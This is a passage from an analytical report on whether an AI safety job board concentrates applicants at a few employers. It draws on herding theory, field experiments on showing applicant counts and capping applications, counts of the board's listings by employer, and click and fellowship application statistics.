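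Jobs also differ from restaurants in ways that discourage herding. A post that suits a policy researcher in London may be useless to an engineer in California, while in the basic cascade model each option is worth the same to everyone. A job also becomes harder to get as more people apply. Banerjee notes that herding weakens when an option's rewards shrink as more people choose it. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) shows that herds cannot occur if crowding can get bad enough to make people switch regardless of what they believe about quality. People may still learn little from each other, because their switching back and forth can reveal nothing about what they know.

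These limits only help if applicants can tell that a job is crowded, which is one argument for publishing applicant numbers. But Jin, Debo and Iravani point out in *Observational learning in large-scale congested service systems* that such information both lets people avoid a queue and leads less informed people to infer quality from its length. A reader who sees that 300 people have applied for a job might look elsewhere or might conclude that the job is excellent.

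Cascades may be more likely among the people who run the boards. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that other journals have rejected a paper and so leans towards rejecting it too. A curator who is unsure about a new employer could likewise be swayed by seeing that a larger board lists it, or that none does. A third curator might then treat the two boards' decisions as independent opinions, even though the second was based on the first.

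Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the information of the first few people, however many have followed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade. If many applicants favour an employer mainly because others seem to, a single credible report about working there could redirect a large share of them.

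## Field experiments on where job seekers apply

Large job sites have run field experiments to test whether having many applicants makes a job more or less attractive to other job seekers. In these experiments, the site randomly chooses which users get a new feature and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The experiments below took place on LinkedIn, Facebook, online marketplaces for remote work and public employment services. None of these is a curated job board for a small field, so the results need adjusting before they are applied to one.

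### Showing how many others have applied

For 16 days in March 2012, LinkedIn showed a random quarter of its active job seekers how many people had already applied for each vacancy they opened. Gee (2017), in *The More You Know*, analysed the results for 2.3 million people and more than 100,000 vacancies. She mainly used the first vacancy each person viewed, so that numbers on earlier pages could not affect the comparison. Among people who opened a vacancy with an application form on LinkedIn, 2.54% of those not shown the number finished applying. Showing the number raised this rate by 0.09 percentage points, or 3.5%. For vacancies on employers' own sites, LinkedIn could only record clicks on the apply button, which rose by 3.6% from a base of 9.6%.

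The size of the number made no consistent difference. If crowds put people off, the increase should have shrunk as the number rose, and if crowds attracted them, it should have grown. Gee found neither pattern, apart from a weak decline when she included every external vacancy people viewed. Her preferred explanation is that seeing any number makes people less unsure about applying, and some of her results fit this. Opposite reactions to crowds may also have partly cancelled each other out. In a survey she ran in 2014, 50% of respondents used the number to avoid competition, 22% to find popular jobs and 27% to reduce uncertainty.

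Facebook got a different result in 2019 on its own job board, which mainly carried full-time jobs that didn't require a degree. It put a short message in the list of search results, where people could see it before opening a vacancy. Vacancies with fewer than five applications had the message "Be one of the first to apply", and in some versions the others showed the number of applications as a range, such as 21 to 50. *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) pools three experiments with about 29 million observations (one per person per experiment). Total applications rose by only 0.59%, but applications to vacancies with fewer than five earlier applicants rose by 3.8%.

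*Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) reports these experiments again with new analyses. The table uses figures from the paper's appendix, converted to applications per 1,000 job seekers.

| Earlier applicants for the vacancy | Applications without the message | Change with the message |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0–4 | 65 | +2.3 |
| 5–20 | 89 | +0.3 |
| 21–50 | 69 | −0.1 |
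| 51–200 | 89 | −0.7 |
| 201 or more | 21 | −0.1 |

Only the changes for vacancies with 0–4 and 51–200 applicants are statistically significant. The least popular vacancies gained 2.3 applications while those with more than 20 applicants lost about 0.9, so most of the gain came from people applying more. The message barely reduced the concentration of applications, as the share going to vacancies with fewer than five applicants rose from 19.5% to 20.1%.

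The increase for vacancies with few applicants also varied across the three experiments, from 0.9% to 6.4%. The same message had more than twice as large an effect in the third experiment as in the second. Fradkin and colleagues found that neither changes in the users nor changes in the number of applicants per vacancy explained this.

The difference between the two sites is most likely due to timing. A Facebook user could compare several vacancies and open the less crowded ones, while a LinkedIn user learned the number only after opening a vacancy. Bhole and colleagues favour this explanation, but they note that LinkedIn's users were also better educated and more often American. The gap between 3.5% and 0.59% partly reflects what the researchers counted. Facebook's message took up space on phone screens, so people who got it saw about 4% fewer vacancies and opened about 2% fewer, but applications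 per vacancy opened rose by about as much as on LinkedIn.

Fradkin and colleagues also asked 1,189 people to choose between pairs of invented jobs with different wages and numbers of applicants. People tended to prefer the job with fewer applicants. When the researchers told them their chance of an offer, this preference weakened by 43%. People therefore seem to use the number of applicants partly to estimate their chances, as directed search theory assumes.

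Bhole and colleagues contrast this with a music-market experiment in which Salganik and colleagues (2006) found that listeners favoured songs that were already popular. The difference makes sense because a listener loses nothing when other people download the same song, while a job applicant faces more competition when other people apply. The music result is therefore a poor guide to how applicants would respond if a job board published applicant numbers. It may be a better guide to people's opinions of employers, since any number of people can admire the same organisation.

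Readers of an AI safety board who want to do good have an extra reason to look for jobs with few applicants, since they are more likely to be needed there. But in a small field, people who saw the job earlier may know the employer well, so their decision not to apply could be a warning. In the model in Fradkin and colleagues' appendix, a low number of applicants attracts people less when earlier job seekers had good information about the job. Curation should reduce this worry, since the board's staff have already judged the job worth listing.

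The message's effect may depend little on the skill level of the job. When the first vacancy in a person's list had fewer than five applicants, the message raised the chance of applying by about a fifth for low-, medium- and high-skill jobs alike. For high-skill jobs, the chance rose from 0.65% to 0.79%, which is only one or two extra applications per 1,000 people who see the vacancy.

### Posting dates and pay

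A vacancy's age gives applicants some idea of the competition. In one version of the Facebook experiment, the site hid how long each vacancy had been open. People opened 3% fewer vacancies and sent 1.8% fewer applications, with the largest drops at vacancies that had fewer than five applicants. Applications became more concentrated, so showing posting dates had helped spread them out.

Applying early seems to help. Among people who applied for the same Facebook vacancy, late applicants had an interview rate more than 65% below that of the first, although stronger candidates may also apply sooner. Stanton and Thomas (2025) found in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* that the average buyer in an online market for short tasks considered only 18 workers before making a hiring decision, and that early applicants were the most likely to be considered.

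An AI safety board that shows posting dates or lists new roles first may therefore help people find roles with fewer applicants. The benefit is smaller if employers wait for a deadline and then read all the applications together. In that case, a job seeker who skips a three-week-old listing as stale may miss a good chance, and a closing date would help more than a posting date.

Pay also affects where people apply. The experiment that VoxChina describes randomly varied the wages offered in real vacancies on a Chinese job board, and higher wages brought in more applications. If an AI company pays more than a nonprofit, a board that prints both salaries could send more people to the company even if the board's staff rate the two jobs equally. A concentration of applications at well-paid employers is therefore weak evidence against a board. Hiding salaries would be a bad remedy, because applicants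 need them.

### Closing a vacancy after enough applications

In *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, Horton and Vasserman tested a stronger measure than telling people about the competition and leaving the choice to them. Their experiment covered 46,000 job posts over four months on a large online market for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. Half of the posts disappeared from public view after 50 active applications or five days, but the employer could reopen a post by clicking a button. They call this a soft cap because employers could easily remove it.

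Only about 7% of employers clicked the button. A later version of the study, *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024), reports an 11% fall in applicants. Employers were just as likely to hire someone, and the researchers found no change in wages, hours worked or the feedback that followed. Most posts lost few or no applicants. The largest losses were at the most popular posts, about 10% of the total, which had drawn about 40% of the applications.

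Job seekers on this site could already see roughly how much competition each post had. Those numbers may have kept applications from being even more concentrated, but applications were still spread unevenly. A board that publishes applicant counts should expect some roles to stay crowded.

The cap raised an applicant's chance of getting a job at a capped post by about 17%. This figure overstates the gain to job seekers as a group because it leaves out people who arrived after the post had closed. The number of hires did not change, so the cap shifted some jobs from late applicants to early ones. Job seekers' overall gain was the time they would have spent on applications with little chance of success.

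The main worry for an AI safety employer is that a better candidate will apply after the cap is reached. Even a slightly weaker hire could be a serious loss in research, and average feedback on freelance jobs would hardly reveal it. The five-day limit would also be a poor fit for a safety nonprofit that asks applicants for a research proposal, whereas applications on the freelance site most often arrived about half an hour after a job was posted.

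The soft cap handles part of this problem because an organisation that wants every possible candidate can reopen its listing, while one with enough good applications can leave it closed. A curated board cannot close an employer's application form, but it can move the listing down or hide it. Some people would still find the job elsewhere, so the effect would probably be weaker than on a site that handles all the applications.

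Another way to reduce crowding is to limit how many applications each person can send or make applying harder. *Managing congestion in matching markets* presents a model in which either step can leave applicants, employers or both better off, because people otherwise send many applications that nobody reads. But making applying harder can deter the candidates an employer wants most. Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021) quotes the results of a field experiment by Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina in Ethiopia, where an employer attracted more talented applicants by offering a small payment for applying. Their estimates suggest that applying was a greater burden for abler job seekers, so a harder application would have put off more of them.

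The Ethiopian job seekers may have faced expenses that a researcher in London doesn't. But an able person with a demanding job has less time for a long form than someone with few other options, so long forms could well put off able applicants in AI safety too. Removing a crowded listing avoids this problem because it adds no work for the people who do apply.

These experiments also come from a time when applications took more effort to write. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes growing concern that AI tools have made applying so easy that people do it indiscriminately. If so, the number of applicants is now a less reliable measure of the real competition than it was in 2012 or 2019, and capping the number of applications could shut out serious candidates if many careless applications arrive first.

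### Recommending jobs to many people at once

A curated board mainly recommends jobs, and recommendations can change both which jobs people look at and how much they search. General advice may not change either. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), an impersonal brochure about the labour market had no overall effect in an earlier trial, though it had some effect on people at risk of long-term unemployment.

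Personal suggestions have done somewhat better. Belot, Kircher and Muller (*Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*) ran an experiment in the United Kingdom in which an online job search platform automatically showed long-term unemployed people other occupations that might suit them as they searched. They began to look at a wider range of occupations. The effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold were positive, and statistically significant among people who searched at least once. The effects were larger for people who had been out of work longer.

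A board can broaden a search in the same way by showing a policy researcher some operations or grantmaking jobs. The finding applies less readily to someone with a good job who is considering a move into AI safety, because that person may already know what else they could do and be choosing between causes rather than occupations. Newcomers who have only heard of research posts at famous companies more closely resemble the people in the British experiment.

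The experiment most relevant to crowding took place in Denmark. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, gave unemployed people vacancy information and recommended occupations on an online dashboard. They first randomised the share of job seekers in each region who would get the advice, and then which individuals got it. This let them see how the value of advice depends on how many others get it, which an ordinary experiment with one treated group cannot show.

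Altmann and colleagues found that personal advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% in regions where less than half of job seekers got it. Where more job seekers got it, they found that recipients harmed one another's prospects by competing for similar vacancies. They call the result a "cautionary tale" about giving personal advice to more people.

Suppose a tip leads people to five overlooked vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. If ten people get the tip, each has a 50% chance of getting one of the jobs. If 50 people get it, each has a 10% chance. The tip is equally accurate and fills five jobs in both cases, but a trial with ten people would greatly overstate how much it helps each of the 50.

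The relevant measure of an AI safety board's reach is the share of people competing for the same jobs who read it. A site unknown to most of the public could still reach most of the plausible candidates for a six-person research group. If it does, showing every reader the same list in the same order resembles a Danish region where nearly everyone gets advice. Personalized matches would not fully solve this, because the Danish recommendations were personalized too.

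However, Altmann and colleagues measured what happened to job seekers, while the people who run a mission-driven board also care about the work that gets done. If two good researchers read the same listing and compete for one post, one of them loses, but the employer may make a better hire. Crowding harms the mission when the rejected candidate would have done valuable work elsewhere, or when another employer goes without a good candidate. So the drop in job seekers' benefits at high shares is a reason to worry about congestion, but it does not show that such a board does less good as its audience grows.

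### Recommendations that allow for crowding

Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues tested an idea related to the congestion-aware recommenders mentioned earlier, which try to avoid sending everyone to the same vacancy. Their experiment in France, reported in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, included about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces that were likely to hire. Their system chose which workplaces to recommend to each person so as to maximise the expected total number of people in work. This aim favours spreading recommendations across workplaces.

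Behaghel and colleagues report that an intervention recommending firms to job seekers raised the rate at which they found short-term jobs by 1%. The recommendations seem to have been good, since an application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as effective as one to the average firm. But people sent only modestly more applications to the recommended firms. *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, an earlier paper by the same team (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2022), analysed about 1.2 million job seekers and 100,000 workplaces and found a 2% increase in job finding among women, partly because they searched harder.

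Readers of a trusted board may follow its advice much more often than French job seekers did. That would increase both the benefit of good recommendations and the harm from giving too many people the same one. The 2.7 figure would not hold if everybody followed the recommendations, because the recommended firms would run out of openings. A board whose readers often follow its advice therefore has more need to coordinate its recommendations than a public agency whose emails most people ignore.

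A small board also has too little data for a statistical model like the French one, with only a few hundred listings and no record of hires. Its staff can instead ask an employer how many suitable candidates it got last time, then stop promoting a role that has plenty and use the space for one that needs more.

Recommendations can also go to employers. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports an experiment in an online labour market where software suggested candidates for employers to invite. Employers who received suggestions filled 20% more of their technical vacancies than those who didn't, with no sign of reduced hiring of other candidates. The suggestions helped most with vacancies likely to get few applicants. This supports headhunting for obscure posts in particular. However, an online marketplace has data on who is available for work, while a headhunter in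 AI safety may have to persuade someone to leave another good job.

### Changes to a board that the results support

The change with the most direct support is to label roles with few applicants in the list, where readers can compare roles. The Facebook experiments suggest that this would bring those roles a few more applications without taking many from others. The board does not need to show high applicant counts too, because Facebook got similar results when it marked only the vacancies with few applicants. This partly answers the objection that high counts would scare off good candidates.

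A board could base the label on clicks on the link to the employer's application form. LinkedIn told users how many people had clicked to apply for external vacancies. Clicks are a rough measure, since many people open a form and leave, but they are good enough to distinguish a role with ten clicks from one with 1,000. Staff could correct the label if an employer reported that it already had enough good candidates.

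Varying the order by reader is promising but has less direct evidence behind it. On Facebook, vacancies shown to more people also got more applications, with a correlation of 0.47, though this may be partly because ranking software can learn to show popular jobs more often. The safest version would shuffle only roles that staff rate about equally and that were posted around the same time. Suppose ten such roles are in a fixed order, and the top three each get 20% of the clicks while the other seven split the rest equally. The Herfindahl index for clicks is then about 0.14. If each reader gets a random order, it falls to 0.10, and the average rating of the jobs at the top stays about the same.

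The same approach would work for newsletters. If there are 30 good roles and room for ten, a board could send three versions, each listing a different ten, to random thirds of its subscribers. Each role would then reach a third of subscribers, whereas a single version would send ten roles to everyone and leave out the other 20. This is only worth doing if the 30 roles are close in quality. If ten are clearly better, most readers should probably still see those ten.

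A soft cap makes sense for roles that attract far more suitable people than the employer can assess. The board could move such a listing down after a set number of clicks and email the employer a button to restore it. The limit should be higher than 50, since clicks greatly outnumber finished applications, and it should not depend on the listing being five days old. There is no good case for using it for a hard-to-fill specialist post that draws many curious visitors but no qualified candidates.

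A board could test any of these changes, but it could reliably detect only larger effects than LinkedIn did. If about 2.5% of people complete an application, a trial needs roughly 490,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as Gee's. Splitting a newsletter's 100,000 subscribers in half would give the same chance of detecting a relative change of about 11%. Clicks are more common than completed applications and easier to record, so it would make sense to measure them first.

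Splitting readers into two groups would still miss the crowding that the Danish experiment found, because both groups compete for the same jobs. To measure the crowding, the board could randomise by role, sending some roles to 20% of subscribers and others to 80%, and then ask each employer how many applicants were good enough to interview. If the roles sent to more subscribers got many more applications but hardly any more applicants worth interviewing, the board could promote roles to fewer people without employers losing many good candidates.

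## Counts of which employers are listed

A board can only send people to employers it lists, so counting listings is an obvious first test of the concentration claim. The largest count covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. A member of the Astra Fellowship, an AI safety programme, got the data from Barnes and analysed it in 2026. The analyst wanted to know which skills employers were looking for, so the results are much more about skills than about employers.

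### Three years of postings

The 3,654 postings came from 540 organisations, an average of about seven each. The analysis gives totals for only two of them, Anthropic with 253 postings (6.9%) and the UK's AI Security Institute with 215 (5.9%). The analysis does not give the combined share of the five or ten largest employers, which is the most important figure for judging the concentration claim. That share could be calculated from the data, since every posting names its employer.

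The two known totals put limits on the Herfindahl index (H) for postings. H can never exceed the largest employer's share, so it was below 0.07 if no employer had more postings than Anthropic. If the remaining postings were spread as evenly as the known totals allow, H would be about 0.01. H would be near 0.07 only if more than a dozen employers each had as many postings as Anthropic, leaving almost none for the other 500 or so. The true value is therefore probably well below 0.07, and perhaps not far from the 0.03 for technical safety staff.

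The analyst also sorted some postings by employer type, using simple rules such as counting any organisation with "university" or "college" in its name as academic. An attempt to sort them with the AI model Claude failed because it labelled many private companies as nonprofits.

| Type of employer | Postings | Share of all | Most common skills |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 17.7% | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
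| 53 nonprofits | 440 | 12.0% | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 10.6% | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | 6.3% | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Not sorted | 1,954 | 53.5% | Not reported |

The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. They averaged 108 postings each, compared with eight per nonprofit, so a regular reader will keep seeing the same few company names even though most postings are from other employers. Public-sector postings are also concentrated, with more than half from the AI Security Institute. The unsorted postings include many from small companies, but they could also include one or two large employers.

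Some employers post the same job twice, and others use one posting to hire several people. The analyst thought neither would change the results much. That is reasonable for the share of postings that ask for each skill, but a company that reposts its jobs more often than others would have a larger share of the postings without offering more jobs.

### The choice of employers depends on skills

80,000 Hours tags each role with one or more skills. Research appears on 43% of the postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, and operations and information security on 19% each. The figure for operations is probably too high because that tag included strategy until mid-2024, and a rough correction brings it down to 15%.

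Combining the skill counts with the employer types gives a better idea of what different applicants face.

| Skill | All postings | At the six AI companies | Companies' share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Information security | 683 | 314 | 46% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 253 | 33% |
| Research | 1,571 | 239 | 15% |
| Policy | 890 | 90 | 10% |

Six companies account for nearly half of the board's computer security postings but one in ten of its policy postings. A complaint that the board mostly lists AI companies could therefore be fair from a security specialist but not from a policy specialist.

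The high share of security jobs among the board's AI company listings largely reflects what the board will list, rather than whom the companies mostly hire. According to 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic*, the company's page on the board, 80,000 Hours staff are only confident recommending Anthropic roles that work on safety and security issues. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* has the same restriction. If a company advertises 100 sales jobs and ten security jobs, the board might list all ten security jobs and none of the sales jobs.

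### 80,000 Hours' own trends

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a 67% increase. The number rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. If the 3,654 postings follow roughly the same definition, the average since then has been around 120 a month.

Nonprofits were the most common type of employer over these two years, although companies and governments briefly overtook them in early 2024. The table of employer types shows more postings from the six AI companies than from nonprofits, but it includes only the 53 nonprofits that the analyst identified and leaves more than half of all postings unsorted. Nonprofits could also lead as a group while the largest single employers are companies.

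80,000 Hours cautions that nonprofits could lead the count because it is itself a nonprofit that works closely with others, and so may be better at finding and judging jobs there than in sectors it knows less well. It also suggests that nonprofits may actually have more than their usual share of the useful jobs, because markets and governments may not respond strongly enough to the danger from AI, which is one reason it prioritises the problem.

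An example from another field supports the first explanation. High Impact Engineers' *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board* counted listings for engineers outside software from October 2022 to February 2024. These listings rose from fewer than five a month to about ten in July 2023, while the total number of new listings on the board stayed roughly steady. 80,000 Hours explained that it had made a special effort to find technical biosecurity roles in June and July, and every engineering role in the email alerts for those two months was in biosecurity. The increase therefore came from the staff's search for these jobs rather than from a sudden rise in hiring.

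The same thing may have happened with AI policy. Policy roles increased after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours put AI governance and policy at the top of its career rankings. Governments were paying much more attention to AI that year, so the ranking can't explain the whole increase. 80,000 Hours also says it has become better at adding jobs over the years, which would raise the later figures even if the number of vacancies had stayed the same.

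In early 2025, 80,000 Hours also reported that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The fall at OpenAI is hard to interpret because the board tightened its rules for OpenAI listings in mid-2024. The company may have had fewer safety jobs, the board may have accepted fewer of them, or both. The fall did not last, as OpenAI had 16 open roles on the board in late June 2024 and 30 in March 2026.

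### What a visitor sees on one day

Counting postings over three years can understate how prominent an employer is, because some listings stay up much longer than others. In late June 2024 the board had 264 open roles in AI safety and policy, and 39 open roles at Anthropic. If all 39 were in that category, Anthropic had 15% of its open roles, more than twice the company's share of postings over the three years.

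The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's listings stay open longer. The average number of open roles equals the number posted each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. Anthropic posted about seven roles a month over the three years, so 39 open roles imply that each stayed open for about five and a half months on average. For AI roles in general, 264 open roles and 105 new ones a month imply an average of two and a half months. The board also had 38 open Anthropic roles on one day in 2026 and 39 on another, which makes unusually heavy posting in spring 2024 a less likely explanation.

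These older listings are far down the page in the "New" order, but they still appear when someone filters by skill or city or opens the employer's page.

The board's list of organisations gives a more recent picture. On one day in 2026, 80,000 Hours had these numbers of open roles at some of the employers with the most:

| Employer | Open roles |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 28 |
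| OpenAI | 28 |
| FAR.AI | 17 |
| Constellation | 15 |
| Apollo Research | 11 |

FAR.AI and Apollo Research study the safety of AI systems, and Constellation runs a research centre. Together, the three companies had 95 roles. Other employers on the same list had at least 158, so the three companies had at most 38% of the roles there. That list covers only about 50 selected employers and collections. The full 80,000 Hours board had 909 open roles across all causes at the end of August 2026, and 95 roles would be about 10% of them. The three companies' share of open AI roles must be between about 10% and 38%, unless AI roles outside the list are very rare.

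80,000 Hours lists all its current roles in a public spreadsheet. Counting the AI roles by employer would take an afternoon and would replace this range with an exact figure. Repeating the count every month would show whether the largest employers' share is growing.

### Vacancies that no curator has chosen

Employers' own hiring systems are a better check on these counts than other boards, which are a poor check because they share so many listings with 80,000 Hours. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) used data from these systems on 17 June 2026 and found 69 open roles at eight organisations.

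These roles were heavily concentrated at a few employers, although no curator had chosen them. According to *Coverage roster* (2026), a companion page, Goodfire had 24, the Center for AI Safety 15 and Apollo Research 12, together 74% of the total. The AI Security Institute had six, Epoch AI five, METR three, and BlueDot Impact and Eleos AI two each. H for these roles is about 0.21, equivalent to an even split among fewer than five employers.

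This value can't be compared with the board's, because H cannot fall below 0.125 with only eight employers. But it does show how unevenly vacancies can be spread across employers before a board selects any. A few organisations were growing quickly that month, and a board that listed every opening would have been just as uneven.

Taking roles straight from employers is also selective, because the snapshot covers only organisations whose systems publish vacancies in a form software can read. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research were left for later because they advertise through Airtable, Notion or similar tools. Small organisations may be more likely to use such tools, so this method could favour larger employers even though nobody judges which jobs to include.

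The snapshot and the board can be compared in the same month for two employers. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute* listed six open roles in June 2026, as did the institute's own system. 80,000 Hours' *Apollo Research* listed four, while Apollo's system listed 12. 80,000 Hours may have rejected eight Apollo roles, or it may not have added them yet, since its board listed 11 on another day that year. A fair comparison would have to match individual jobs on the same date.

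The two kinds of source agree more closely on experience. 80,000 Hours found that its AI roles were mostly for people with one to nine years of experience, with fewer for beginners. In the snapshot, only 6% of roles were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title. According to *Method & limitations* (2026), a role counted as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if it asked for no more than two years' experience. The share of such roles at Anthropic was nearly the same. The shortage of entry-level jobs on the board is therefore probably real, rather than a result of its staff choosing senior roles. Both kinds of source leave out jobs that employers fill privately, which tend to be senior.

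### Choosing a baseline

A large employer can dominate a board simply because it has more jobs to fill. Checking whether the board favours that employer requires dividing its share of listings by its share of all vacancies that meet the board's criteria. A result above 1 means the board overrepresents the employer.

Including ineligible jobs in the baseline can make an overrepresented employer look underrepresented. For example, a company might have 700 vacancies, of which only the 40 in safety or security are eligible, while a group of nonprofits has 160 vacancies, all eligible. If the board lists 30 of the company's jobs and 80 of the nonprofits', the company has 27% of the listings and 20% of the eligible vacancies, so it is overrepresented by about a third. But the company has 81% of all vacancies, so the board would seem strongly biased against it if the baseline were all vacancies.

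OpenAI is a real example of this. For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied the careers pages of leading AI companies in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They found that 21 of OpenAI's open roles, or 3%, were in chip development, which implies about 700 open roles in total. The 80,000 Hours board listed 30 OpenAI roles that month, or about 4% of that total.

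Most of the other 96% would not have qualified for an AI safety board. Sales and related work made up 28% of OpenAI's open roles and 31% of Anthropic's, up from less than a fifth at both companies a year earlier. Research made up only 7% at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. OpenAI's 7% is about 50 roles, many of them probably about making models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson do not give a separate figure for safety and security, so the number of eligible roles is unknown.

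Even the total number of vacancies is uncertain. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* counted 708 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, about as many as Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply for OpenAI alone. Hiring may have changed between the two counts, or the methods of counting jobs on the careers pages may have differed. Totals are also hard to compare across companies. Google's existing sales force sells Google DeepMind's models, so DeepMind has little need to advertise sales jobs. Its 28 listings would therefore make up a larger share of its vacancies than OpenAI's 28, even if the board applied the same criteria to both companies.

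People can also disagree about which jobs are eligible. 80,000 Hours counts information security jobs at AI companies because stolen models could do great harm. Someone who thinks this work mostly protects the companies' commercial interests would leave them out. Without the security postings, the six companies' share of the three-year total falls from 17.7% to 11.1%, and Anthropic's falls from 6.9% to 4.6%. The 4.6% figure is close to Anthropic's share of the field's workforce, about 3.6% by the 2025 headcount, though that estimate includes only Anthropic's technical safety staff.

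A proper test would start with every vacancy at a sample of employers on one day, taken from their own websites. Reviewers would read the job descriptions, with employers' names removed, and judge which jobs met the board's criteria. They could then compare the share of each employer's eligible jobs that the board had listed. If the board had listed 80% of those at Anthropic and 40% of those at small nonprofits, it would be adding to the concentration of listings. If it had listed 60% at both, Anthropic's prominence would come from the number of eligible jobs it had.

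## Records of clicks and applications

In early 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that readers of its job board clicked through to employers' own advertisements more than 10,000 times a month. By 2024 the figure was about 80,000 a month. The table gives the yearly totals from 80,000 Hours' (2025) review of its programmes, with the average number of clicks per vacancy added.

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
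|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Some of this growth came from a larger audience, which 80,000 Hours paid to build. Its newsletter grew from about 179,000 subscribers to 563,000 over the same years, and it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. It also attributes some of the growth to improvements to the board.

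Growth may have slowed since then. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), the board missed its click target for the last quarter of 2025 because the team prioritised a personalised user portal. The team also tested other ranking algorithms that quarter and found the existing one performed best, but the update doesn't give the measure. If the measure was clicks, the test could have favoured an algorithm that shows people employers they already recognise.

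According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety and policy roles received about 240,000 clicks in 2024, a quarter of the total. The board added about 105 AI-related roles a month that year, so these averaged roughly 190 clicks each, compared with about 170 for other roles. The gap is too small to mean much, and the click and role counts may use different definitions of AI roles. The totals combine all employers, so they don't show how concentrated the clicks were on a few of them.

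### From a click to an application

Most people who click on a job advertisement don't apply. Appcast's *Recruitment Marketing Benchmark Report* (2026) counted 302 million clicks and 27.4 million applications for American job advertisements in 2025, or about one application for every 11 clicks.

The rate for AI safety jobs could be quite different. Readers of a specialist board may be more serious about applying, but the forms can take much longer. ERA, a nonprofit that ran a summer research fellowship on AI and other threats to humanity's future, asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form. The 17 successful applicants who answered a survey spent an average of 6.8 hours.

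The employer with the most clicks may also not be the one with the most applications. Suppose a famous company's post gets 1,000 clicks, many from people who are only curious, and 4% lead to an application. A little-known nonprofit's post gets 300 clicks, and 20% lead to an application. The company gets 77% of the clicks but only 40 applications, while the nonprofit gets 60.

### Application totals at fellowships

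Most of the published application totals come from fellowships. These are temporary programmes, often for newcomers, that usually pair each participant with a mentor for a research project. The table shows five of them.

| Programme | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPAR, 2026 | 6,000 | Over 500 | Under 12 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 17 |
| Pivotal, typical round | About 700–800 | About 25 | About 30 |
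| ERA, one early round | 631 | 31 | 20 |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 9 |

SPAR, a large research training programme run by the nonprofit Kairos, received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, which would be an acceptance rate of at least 8%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant who got into an earlier round put its acceptance rate at about 18% and said the odds varied a lot between projects.

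In *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), MATS, another research fellowship, reports how many people got through each stage of its selection.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
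| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first removed only the applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest for research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and this step removed 1,187 people, more than any other. Mentors therefore had to consider only 804 of the 2,203 applicants.

Crowding is less useful to a programme if it can't tell which applicants are best. MATS (2026) compared information from people's applications with their mentors' later ratings of them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds. A coding test that strongly predicted who got in did not predict the ratings at all. MATS could only rate people it had admitted, so these figures probably understate how well applications separate good candidates from bad ones. Still, the earlier calculation that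 the best of 267 applicants will be at the 99.6th percentile assumed that employers could identify that person. Because selection is this noisy, a popular employer gains less from its extra applicants than that calculation implies.

The number of applicants to a track or programme is a poor guide to their chances of getting in. At MATS, 1,683 people chose the experimental research track and 6.4% of them got an offer, while 445 chose policy and strategy and 3.8% got one. People could choose several tracks, so some of these offers came through another track. SPAR received about two-thirds of the applications to SPAR, MATS and Pivotal, but had more than three-quarters of the places. Pivotal received the fewest applications but had the most per place.

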